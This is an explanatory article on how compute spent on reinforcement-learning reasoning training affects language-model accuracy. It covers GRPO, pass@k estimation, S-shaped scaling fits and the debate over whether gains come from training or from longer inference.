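# Scaling Laws for Reasoning Training, and How to Tell New Abilities from Better Use of Old Ones

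## How reasoning models are trained and what a scaling law claims

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in late 2024 but did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in January 2025, and developers have since put far more computing power into this kind of training. Researchers disagree about how much the extra computing power will improve the models, and about whether the training teaches a model anything it could not do before.

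### From base model to reasoning model

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The standard measure of its error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always put all its probability on the right token would have a loss of zero. Pretraining produces the base model, which can already solve some hard problems some of the time.

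Reasoning training starts from there. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero, and one step on one maths problem goes as follows. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the answers differ. A program picks the final result out of each answer and compares it with the known solution. A correct result earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required layout. Nobody grades the working. The algorithm then turns each reward r_i into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

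A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and count only the reward for correctness, 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of correct answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Two mechanisms keep the step small. One removes the incentive to push an answer's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

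DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each covering 32 problems and 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Over that run, the model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm that needs more memory because it trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group's average score in place of that estimate.

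If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens mostly when a problem is much too easy or much too hard. For example, if a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 will contain no correct answer about 85% of the time.

### Three places to spend compute

A developer can use compute for pretraining, reasoning training or answering questions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), reports that R1-Zero's reasoning training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of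 its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased its reasoning-training compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Much of the compute in reasoning training is used to generate answers. In a typical run from the same paper, 64 of 80 GPUs only generated answers, while the other 16 updated the model. Generating these answers counts as training compute because its purpose is to change the model.

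Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, and it depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, Noam Brown described how fast it has grown at OpenAI: o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours.

The effects of training compute and inference compute are hard to separate. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although the reward included no term for length. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. A rise in score during reasoning training may therefore come partly from better reasoning per token and partly from more tokens, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

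### The power law for loss

The idea that more compute buys a predictable improvement comes from pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, over some eight orders of magnitude. Under that rule ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, every time. Their formula had no floor, though they noted that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can guess every next word. Later the same year *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) split the loss into an irreducible part and a part that shrinks as a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also fitted an irreducible term in 2022, in their work on dividing a compute budget between model size and data, and *Scaling Collapse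 Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) credits them for the concept. The usual form is now

L(C) = L_inf + a·C^(-b)

where C is compute, L_inf is the floor, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data.

Including a floor in the formula can change the fitted exponent considerably. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) refitted the published points for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its smaller relatives both ways. Without a floor, the exponent was 0.067 and the curve explained 96% of the variation. With a floor, the exponent was 0.120 and the curve explained 99.99%. The two curves are close over much of the data but then diverge permanently, because the first approaches zero while the second approaches a fixed positive value.

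A curve with three adjustable constants can pass near most smooth sets of points, so a close fit is weak evidence for a scaling law. To count as a law, the curve must predict runs larger than any used to fit it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the standard example. OpenAI fitted the formula with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the big run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI made a forecast that accurately predicted the final loss. Even such a law is an empirical regularity that may describe behaviour without explaining its cause, as Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*. It is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a different training method or kind of data.

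### Why accuracy needs another curve

Reasoning training aims at correct answers, and its results are usually measured by accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. If a model scores 50% and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 100% after five such increases, so the straight-line trend must end by then at the latest. Accuracy also has a lower limit. A weak model fails nearly every problem, and its first improvements barely change its score. Accuracy then rises faster as many problems come within the model's ability together, and slows again when few unsolved problems remain. This tends to produce an S-shaped curve. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that as the models in one family grew, their loss followed a power law while the share of programming problems they solved followed an S-shaped curve.

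To avoid this problem with GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law to minus the logarithm of the pass rate, which can keep shrinking towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. The forecasts for short programming problems were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. But the logarithm is undefined for a problem that a model never solves, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method also assumes that accuracy eventually approaches 100%. Khatri and colleagues instead fit reasoning training with an S-shaped curve that can level off below 100%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such a curve and a log-linear one both fit the observed range closely.

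### Pass@1 and pass@k

Accuracy also depends on how many tries the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times running with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

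If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If training then raises the single-attempt rate to 50%, pass@1 on this problem rises by 49 points, but pass@256 rises by fewer than 8.

In practice nobody knows p, and the obvious remedy of putting the observed success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. With a true rate of 1% and 200 samples, the average estimate of pass@100 would be about 55%, when the right figure is 63%. Chen and colleagues gave an estimator that avoids the error. Draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

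1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the proportion of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove the estimator unbiased by averaging over exactly those sets, and they also show that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out two conditions for using it: the samples must be independent draws from the model, and n must be reasonably large relative to k.

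*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) observes that pass@k for a single problem follows from its pass@1. Over a set of problems, however, two models with the same average pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. Suppose both average 50%, but one solves every problem half the time, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. As the number of attempts grows, the first model's pass@k approaches 100% and the second's stays at 50%.

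Pass@k has its own weaknesses as a measure of ability. It depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how freely the model departs from its most probable tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@k also assumes there is some way to recognise the correct answer among the k samples. Their strongest model solved 77.5% of problems when the tests were used to choose from 100 samples, but 44.5% when the choice was made without the tests, by taking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

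### What the training maximises

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on one attempt is p, the probability of a correct answer. The average of p over the training problems is pass@1, and the usual reasoning training is single-shot optimisation in the sense that it maximises this average. Although the model writes 16 answers per problem, each answer is rewarded separately, with no bonus when at least one in the group is correct.

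GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts in training. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that plain reinforcement learning maximises p itself, while GRPO, in an idealised form, maximises the arcsine of the square root of p. The arcsine rises whenever p does, so the goal for any one problem is unchanged. But under GRPO, a small gain in p counts about five times as much on a problem with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% rate. Davis and Recht also stress that, whatever the formula, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if the base model never produces a correct answer and nobody supplies one.

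Training for single-attempt success can change pass@k, because raising p on a problem raises pass@k on that problem for every k. Pass@k over a whole set falls only if training lowers the success rate on some problems while raising it on others, and whether that happens has to be tested by experiment. The choice of objective has a measurable effect. Walder and Karkhanis trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on mathematics, once for pass@1 and once for pass@8. The version trained for pass@1 scored 22.2% in one attempt and 42.6% in sixteen, while the version trained for pass@8 scored 20.7% and 48.4%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests that such trade-offs arise because training for pass@k shifts weight between problems, and the resulting update can point away from the one that would improve pass@1.

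### Two questions and four views

The first question is whether performance rises predictably with the compute spent on reasoning training, and whether the gains will continue. The second is whether the training creates new abilities or makes a model succeed more often, in one attempt, at what it could already do. DeepSeek's account is consistent with both answers to the second question. In the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe new reasoning capabilities emerging, but also conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which training unlocks.

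Four views have formed around these questions:

- Reasoning training follows regular curves, so that a developer with a stable method can forecast a large run from the early part of it or from smaller runs.
- Further gains are available but increasingly expensive, and most of them come from models that think longer over each question.
- Reasoning training makes existing abilities more reliable; in the terms of *ANCORA* (2026), it sharpens results at small k without necessarily widening the boundary of what the model can reason out.
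- Reasoning training, given enough of it on suitable problems, builds abilities that the base model did not have, under some workable definition of "did not have".

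## The view that reasoning training follows predictable curves

Supporters of this view think developers can forecast reasoning training much as they forecast pretraining. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that his company sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning that it saw in pretraining, both on maths contests and on "a wide variety of RL tasks", but he gave no figures. The most detailed public evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who worked largely at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their experiments. They wanted a reliable way to project the results of a long training run from a short one. Nobody had such a method, so developers could compare training methods only by running each at great expense.

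### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues describe a training run with the formula

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass@1 score on problems kept out of training, and C is the training compute spent so far on reasoning training, in GPU-hours. The other symbols are constants:

- R0 is the score at the start of reasoning training.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
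- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets the steepness. A larger B squeezes the climb into a narrower range of compute around Cmid.

Suppose that R0 is 0.30, A is 0.60, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 hours, Cmid/C is 10, so the model has made one eleventh of its total gain of 0.30, and its score is 0.327. After 10,000 hours, it has made half the gain and scores 0.450. After 100,000 hours, Cmid/C is 0.1, and the score is 0.30 + 0.30/1.1, or 0.573. After a million hours, the score is still only 0.597. If B were 2 instead of 1, the score would be lower after 1,000 hours, at 0.303, but higher after 100,000, at 0.597.

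This curve is closer to the power law of pretraining than it looks. When C is much larger than Cmid, the term (Cmid/C)^B is small, and dividing by one plus a small number is nearly the same as multiplying by one minus it. The formula then becomes

R ≈ A − D/C^B, where D = (A − R0)·Cmid^B

which is a power law with a ceiling. The two differ at low compute, where the S-curve flattens out at R0 and the power law falls without limit. A researcher who uses the power law therefore has to discard the early part of the run, and reasoning training provides few points to begin with. The longest run in the study gave about 75 for the fit.

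The forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to that run's scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as the scores from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, which is too late for a forecast to be of much use.

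### Forecasting the second half of a run

The main experiments began with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on written-out solutions. Khatri and colleagues took a public collection of about 53,000 maths problems, held out 1,000 at random and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each held-out problem, and the average share of correct answers gave one point on the curve. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. During this period, roughly one pass through the training problems, the score rises almost in a straight line and the less stable methods behave erratically.

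For the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and let the run continue to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the forecast. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, fitting the first 16,000 hours and forecasting up to 45,000. A series of smaller runs, fitted to 8,000 hours and continued to 16,000, also followed their curves. To measure how much runs differ by chance, they ran the same recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, and they adopted 0.02 as the margin of error.

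These forecasts covered an easy stretch of the curve. With the constants published for the 100,000-hour run (B of 1.70 and Cmid of 10,909), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The score could rise by at most three percentage points in the second half, not much more than the margin of error, so a guess that it would rise slightly would have come close. The forecast also extended to only twice the compute, a far smaller step than OpenAI took when it forecast GPT-4's loss.

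The stability of the fitted ceiling is better evidence. Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.645 from three different starting points in the first half of the run, and 0.655 from the whole run. A developer halfway through such a run could therefore predict with some confidence that another 50,000 hours would add very little.

### What moves the ceiling

A ceiling of 0.645 sounds like a limit to progress, but it belongs to one combination of model, data and method. Supporters of this view expect gains to continue partly because developers can change the combination. The fitted values for several of the larger runs show how much the ceiling can move:

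| Run | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch of 512 instead of 768 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow progress toward it. With either change, the model needs more than four times as much compute to make half of its gain. A developer who compared these settings after a few thousand hours would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues regard avoiding this mistake as the main practical use of the curve, since a developer can estimate A and B from early results and identify a method that starts slowly but finishes ahead.

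The loss type, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, also had a large effect on the ceiling. GRPO and its variant DAPO drop a token from the update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a set limit, while CISPO keeps the token but limits its weight. CISPO gave a much higher ceiling than DAPO, and so did GSPO, which computes the ratio for a whole answer instead of for each token. With DAPO, loosening the limit first raised the ceiling and then lowered it.

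The other detail was numerical precision. The GPUs that generate the answers and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small mismatches distort it. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic on both sets of GPUs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Because the model's knowledge and training problems had not changed, at least part of the lower ceiling had come from rounding error.

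Other choices mainly affected training speed. They include how to average the loss over tokens and answers, how to scale the advantages, whether to drop problems that the model has nearly mastered, and how to coordinate the GPUs. In the better GPU arrangement, the GPUs that generate answers receive new parameters as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer, which wastes less time. The model reaches about the same ceiling sooner.

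The line between the two groups of choices is less firm than this suggests. After combining the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues reverted one option at a time and trained each version for 16,000 hours. Every version reached nearly the same ceiling, including the one with the old loss and the one without the precision fix. Going back to DAPO mostly made the climb less steep, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision fix did matter again on Llama 4 Scout. Several of the fixes seem to guard against the same kinds of instability, so each adds little when the others are in place. The 0.52 and 0.61 also come from runs of only a few thousand hours, because the early versions of the method broke down after that.

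A run follows a predictable curve only if training stays stable. Khatri and colleagues found that one warning sign of instability is the share of answers the model fails to finish within the token limit. When this share reached 10 to 15%, performance usually declined and did not recover. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable in this way after 6,000 hours. When they trained the 8B model with ScaleRL, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

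They also tested a rival predictor, entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Some researchers had proposed that entropy predicts how much a run can improve the model. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost the same entropy at every step, but the larger batch gave much better results on other tests.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

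A developer cannot use one model's curve to predict what would happen with a bigger model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of size using 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which runs from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models share one architecture, so size is the main difference between them. Tan and colleagues trained them with GRPO on 50,000 maths problems and tested them on 500 others from the same source.

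Their measure is the "test loss" L, which here means the share of test problems the model gets wrong, or one minus pass@1. It is a different quantity from the loss in pretraining. They found that

log L(N, X) = −k(N)·log X + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters, X is either the training compute or the amount of training data, and E(N) sets the starting level for a model of that size. The learning efficiency k(N) determines how fast the errors fall. If k is 0.10, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by about 0.79. A model that fails 60% of problems would then fail about 48% after one tenfold increase and 38% after two.

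Learning efficiency depends on size through a second formula:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the maximum efficiency that models approach as they grow, and N0 is the size at which a model reaches half of it. Doubling a model from N0 to twice N0 raises its efficiency from 50% to 67% of the maximum, while doubling it from ten times N0 to twenty times N0 raises it from 91% to 95%. Larger models learn faster, but each further increase in size helps less.

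Tan and colleagues tested the formulas in two ways. First, they fitted the formulas to the models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and forecast the efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model. Second, they fitted the formulas to the early steps of each model's training and forecast the rest. They report that the forecasts closely matched the results in both tests. The first test forecasts a model outside the fitted data, which Khatri and colleagues did not attempt, but that model is only 2.25 times the size of the next largest.

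The levelling off affects the choice of model size. Up to 32 billion parameters, training a larger model for fewer steps gave the lowest error for a fixed amount of reasoning-training compute. The choice between 32 and 72 billion was less clear. At first the 32-billion model did better for the same compute, because each step used less and it could take more of them. Khatri and colleagues also found a large advantage for size, with Llama 4 Scout surpassing the 8B model's results using a sixth of the reasoning-training compute. Neither comparison counts the extra pretraining that the larger model needed.

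The two teams' formulas differ in the long run. In the formula of Tan and colleagues, efficiency levels off as models grow, but any one model's error rate keeps falling towards zero as compute increases, which amounts to assuming a ceiling of 100%. Khatri and colleagues estimated the ceiling from their data and found it was well below 100%. When they tried a power law, it also implied a ceiling of 100% until they used late data. This is a reason to treat the formula of Tan and colleagues as a description of the range they measured.

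### Dividing compute within a run

The curves so far relate performance to total compute, but a developer must also decide how to divide it. The number of answers in a run is the product of three quantities:

C = problems per step × answers per problem × number of steps

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide each compute budget, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They used three starting models but ran most of the experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They varied the number of answers per problem from 8 to 2,048 and the number of problems per step from 32 to 1,024.

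They prepared an easy set and a hard set of maths problems. The starting model solved each easy problem on 30 to 60% of its attempts and each hard problem on at most one attempt in 16. For each setting, they plotted the score on held-out problems against compute and fitted a curve. They recorded which setting was ahead at each compute budget.

As the budget grew, the best number of answers per problem rose and then levelled off. It levelled off at 512 on the easy set, where even 2,048 brought no further improvement, and at a lower number on the hard set. More answers per problem make a rare success easier to catch, but at a fixed budget they also mean fewer training steps, and many of the extra answers go to problems that the model never solves. Cheng and colleagues found it better to take more steps on the problems where the model was already having some success.

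Runs with few answers per problem improved quickly and then stopped, while runs with many kept improving. A developer who trained only with 8 answers per problem could therefore mistake that setting's limit for the model's. The number of problems per step made much less difference. On the easy set, changing it moved the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of answers per problem. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of answers per problem hardly mattered, but they varied it only from 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size the same.

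Cheng and colleagues attribute the value of extra answers per problem to interference between problems. If a model trained on a single problem, more steps should in theory help more than more answers. With many problems, however, an update that helps with one can harm another. Even in the easy set, the model's success rate on some problems fell from at least 30% to near zero by the end of training. More answers per problem made progress more even across problems.

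Cheng and colleagues measured both pass@4 and how often all four attempts were correct. On the easy set, using many answers per problem mostly improved the second measure, so the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve. On the hard set, it mostly improved pass@4. The same increase in training compute can therefore produce different kinds of gain, depending on how difficult the problems are for the starting model.

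This work suggests that training settings can be predicted as well as scores. The rise and levelling off recurred with all three models and with two other training algorithms, but the final level varied, so a developer would have to measure it again for each new model and set of problems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which concerns single agents rather than language models, similarly finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in training compute.

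### Straight lines from a large developer

Academic experiments use models that are small by the standards of the leading companies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) plots a commercial model's performance against the number of reasoning training steps. Both pass@1 and pass@16 rose log-linearly on the training problems, and accuracy rose smoothly on tasks held out from training. Meta concludes that its reinforcement learning gives predictable gains that carry over to new tasks, and that it makes the model more reliable without narrowing the variety of its reasoning.

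The rise in pass@16 matters for that last claim because, if training had only made the model repeat the approach it already used most often, pass@1 could have risen while pass@16 stayed flat or fell. But Meta describes the pass@16 result only for the training problems, and describes only accuracy for the held-out tasks. Meta also gives no fitted formula or advance forecast, so the results show a regular trend but don't test whether it could have been predicted.

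Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a step uses more compute when the model writes longer answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that answers grew longer during training runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, but the logarithm of GPU-hours still rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of steps, and the two measures led to similar conclusions. Muse Spark's answers may have changed less regularly. Meta penalised long thinking during training, and on some tests the answers first grew, then became much shorter, then grew again.

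A log-linear trend like Meta's, or the one in OpenAI's earlier charts for o1, could be the middle of an S-curve. In the worked example, the score rises by 0.123 between 1,000 and 10,000 hours and by another 0.123 between 10,000 and 100,000. A developer with only those three measurements would see a straight line and forecast 0.695 for a million hours, but the curve gives 0.597. Measurements from the middle of an S-curve give little information about where it levels off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about its own runs, most of which were too short to level off, and replaces the S-curve with a simpler approximation that has no ceiling to estimate.

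Meta's plots suggest that a leading company's training was still in the productive part of the curve in early 2026. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues support a different claim, that a developer can locate the ceiling once a run's curve has begun to bend towards it.

### What the studies hold fixed

Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. In their experiments, they spent more compute by training on the same maths problems more times. Their held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve predicts performance on more problems of the same kind. They deliberately tested this way, following the practice in pretraining research, and found that scores on the AIME 2024 competition also rose. In one run they trained on maths and programming together, and performance in each subject followed its own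 regular curve.

Repeating training problems can make up for having fewer of them, up to a point. Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on the same total number of examples but with different amounts of repetition. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to clear overfitting, in which a model improves on its training problems at the expense of new ones. Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of answers per problem depends on the size of the problem set. With 6,000 problems, performance continued to improve up to 512 answers per problem, but with 500 problems it peaked at 256 and then got worse.

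Each study also starts from particular models. Tan and colleagues used one model family and one algorithm, and presented the problems in order from easy to hard. Meta reports on one model and does not describe the problems it was trained on. Khatri and colleagues say the natural next step is a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and training data together. Researchers have since begun to look for such a law in small models they pretrain themselves.

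The type of problem may be the most important restriction. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from mathematics. Tan and colleagues trained models on maths problems, and the models improved on other maths tests, from school exercises to competition problems. The models improved only slightly on programming and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

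## The view that further gains are costly and come mostly from longer thinking

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in several essays in the autumn of 2025 that progress from reasoning training could become too expensive to sustain for long. He accepts that the gains have been large and roughly log-linear. But he calculates that developers need far more extra compute to get a given gain from reasoning training than from longer answers, and that they could afford this only because they started with so little compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied in February 2026, accepting part of the argument but questioning his numbers.

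### The o1 charts

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, includes two charts that plot the model's pass@1 on AIME against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The first chart shows the compute used for reasoning training, and the second shows the compute the model used to answer. The points in each chart lie close to a straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

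In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compares the two slopes. He reads each axis as covering a hundredfold increase, or two tenfold steps. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold step. More reasoning training raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per step. Ord treats the second slope as half of the first, or 15 points per step. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold steps, a 10,000-fold increase in reasoning training, compared with a 100-fold increase in inference compute. The same rule implies that ten times more reasoning training raises the score about as much as making answers three times as long.

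The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to how one reads the chart. If the slope is left at 16.5 points, the climb takes about 4,300 times more compute, and if the slope is 20 points, it takes 1,000 times more. All three figures are far above 100, so the direction of Ord's conclusion is more certain than its magnitude.

The reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), objects that the axes have no numbers, that there are few points, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see. Ord had already answered the first objection in the November 2025 version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which reproduces a later copy of the charts. OpenAI marked the relative amounts of compute on that copy, and the markings confirm the hundredfold range. The other two objections stand. Public data of this kind remains so scarce that Nathan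 Lambert, who works on open language models, used the same 2024 charts in a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the length of o1's answers at each point on the training chart. If the answers got longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, the gain from training at a fixed answer length was smaller than Ord's slope implies.

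### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

Ord tested his rule on a chart from OpenAI's launch video for o3. The chart shows scores on another version of AIME over four tenfold increases in reasoning-training compute, the first three for o1 and the fourth for o3. The score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the slope on the first chart.

Ord's second check compares the models at different answer lengths. Training compute rose tenfold from o1 to o3, so his rule implies that o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens, and it did on OpenAI's charts. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

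The GPT-5 comparison adds little evidence, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reasoning training GPT-5 received. Ord notes that the result would fit another tenfold increase, but this assumes the rule he is testing. Successive models also differ in ways other than training compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which would rule out better pretraining as a cause of the gains. But OpenAI could still have used better problems and algorithms for the later models. If so, some of the gains came from those improvements, and extra compute alone would have produced even less than Ord estimates.

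Epoch AI draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same possibility. If better methods make the curve steeper, a slope from 2024 is a poor guide to later training. It cites the ScaleRL recipe of Khatri and colleagues, which had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests. If OpenAI doubled its slope, the climb from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more reasoning training instead of 10,000 times more, and Ord's gap would disappear. Epoch AI concedes that the ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. It also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reasoning training was a small part of its costs. It thinks developers have probably become much more efficient since then, largely by building better and more varied tasks.

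### Better answers or longer ones

A reasoning model can beat its base model by answering better at the same length or by making good use of a longer answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the two. He used Epoch AI's test results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model.

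He plotted Sonnet 3.7's score at several answer lengths and drew a line through the points. He then marked the base model's score at its own, much shorter length. The vertical distance from that mark to the line is the gain at equal length, and the remaining rise along the line is the gain from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
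|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. The AIME figure is the least certain because the base model scored near zero, where a straight-line estimate is unreliable. Ord reports that with an S-shaped curve, too, the gain at equal length was much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

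Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had previously used the same data to suggest that the gains were split evenly between training and longer output. They used Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode turned off to measure what training had added. But they acknowledged that even in that mode the model wrote about twice as much as its base model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length. Ord's method corrects for this.

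However, the table does not separate the effects of training from those of length. Without reasoning training, the base model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, and the data include no test of this. All 34 points on MATH level 5 may therefore depend on the training. Ord agrees that training makes the longer answers productive. His figures are more informative about cost, since a developer pays for training once but pays for 30 times as many tokens each time the model answers at that length.

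Results from programming contests are similar. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 given further reinforcement learning on programming problems. This training raised its rating on Codeforces, a contest website, from 1673 to 1807. OpenAI then had the model write many programs for each problem and chose among them with a hand-designed procedure, which raised the rating to 2214. Sampling and selection added about three times as many points as the extra training, although OpenAI does not give the compute for either.

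But o3 reached 2724 without the hand-designed procedure. The two models also attempted the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where a gold medal took about 360 points and a contestant could submit at most 50 programs per problem. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, and its best 50 submissions earned 213 points. It needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach 362. o3 wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem and scored 396 when OpenAI submitted the 50 it had thought about longest. More training had replaced much of the repeated sampling, but not the long thinking. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reports a tenfold increase in inference-time reasoning alongside the tenfold increase in training.

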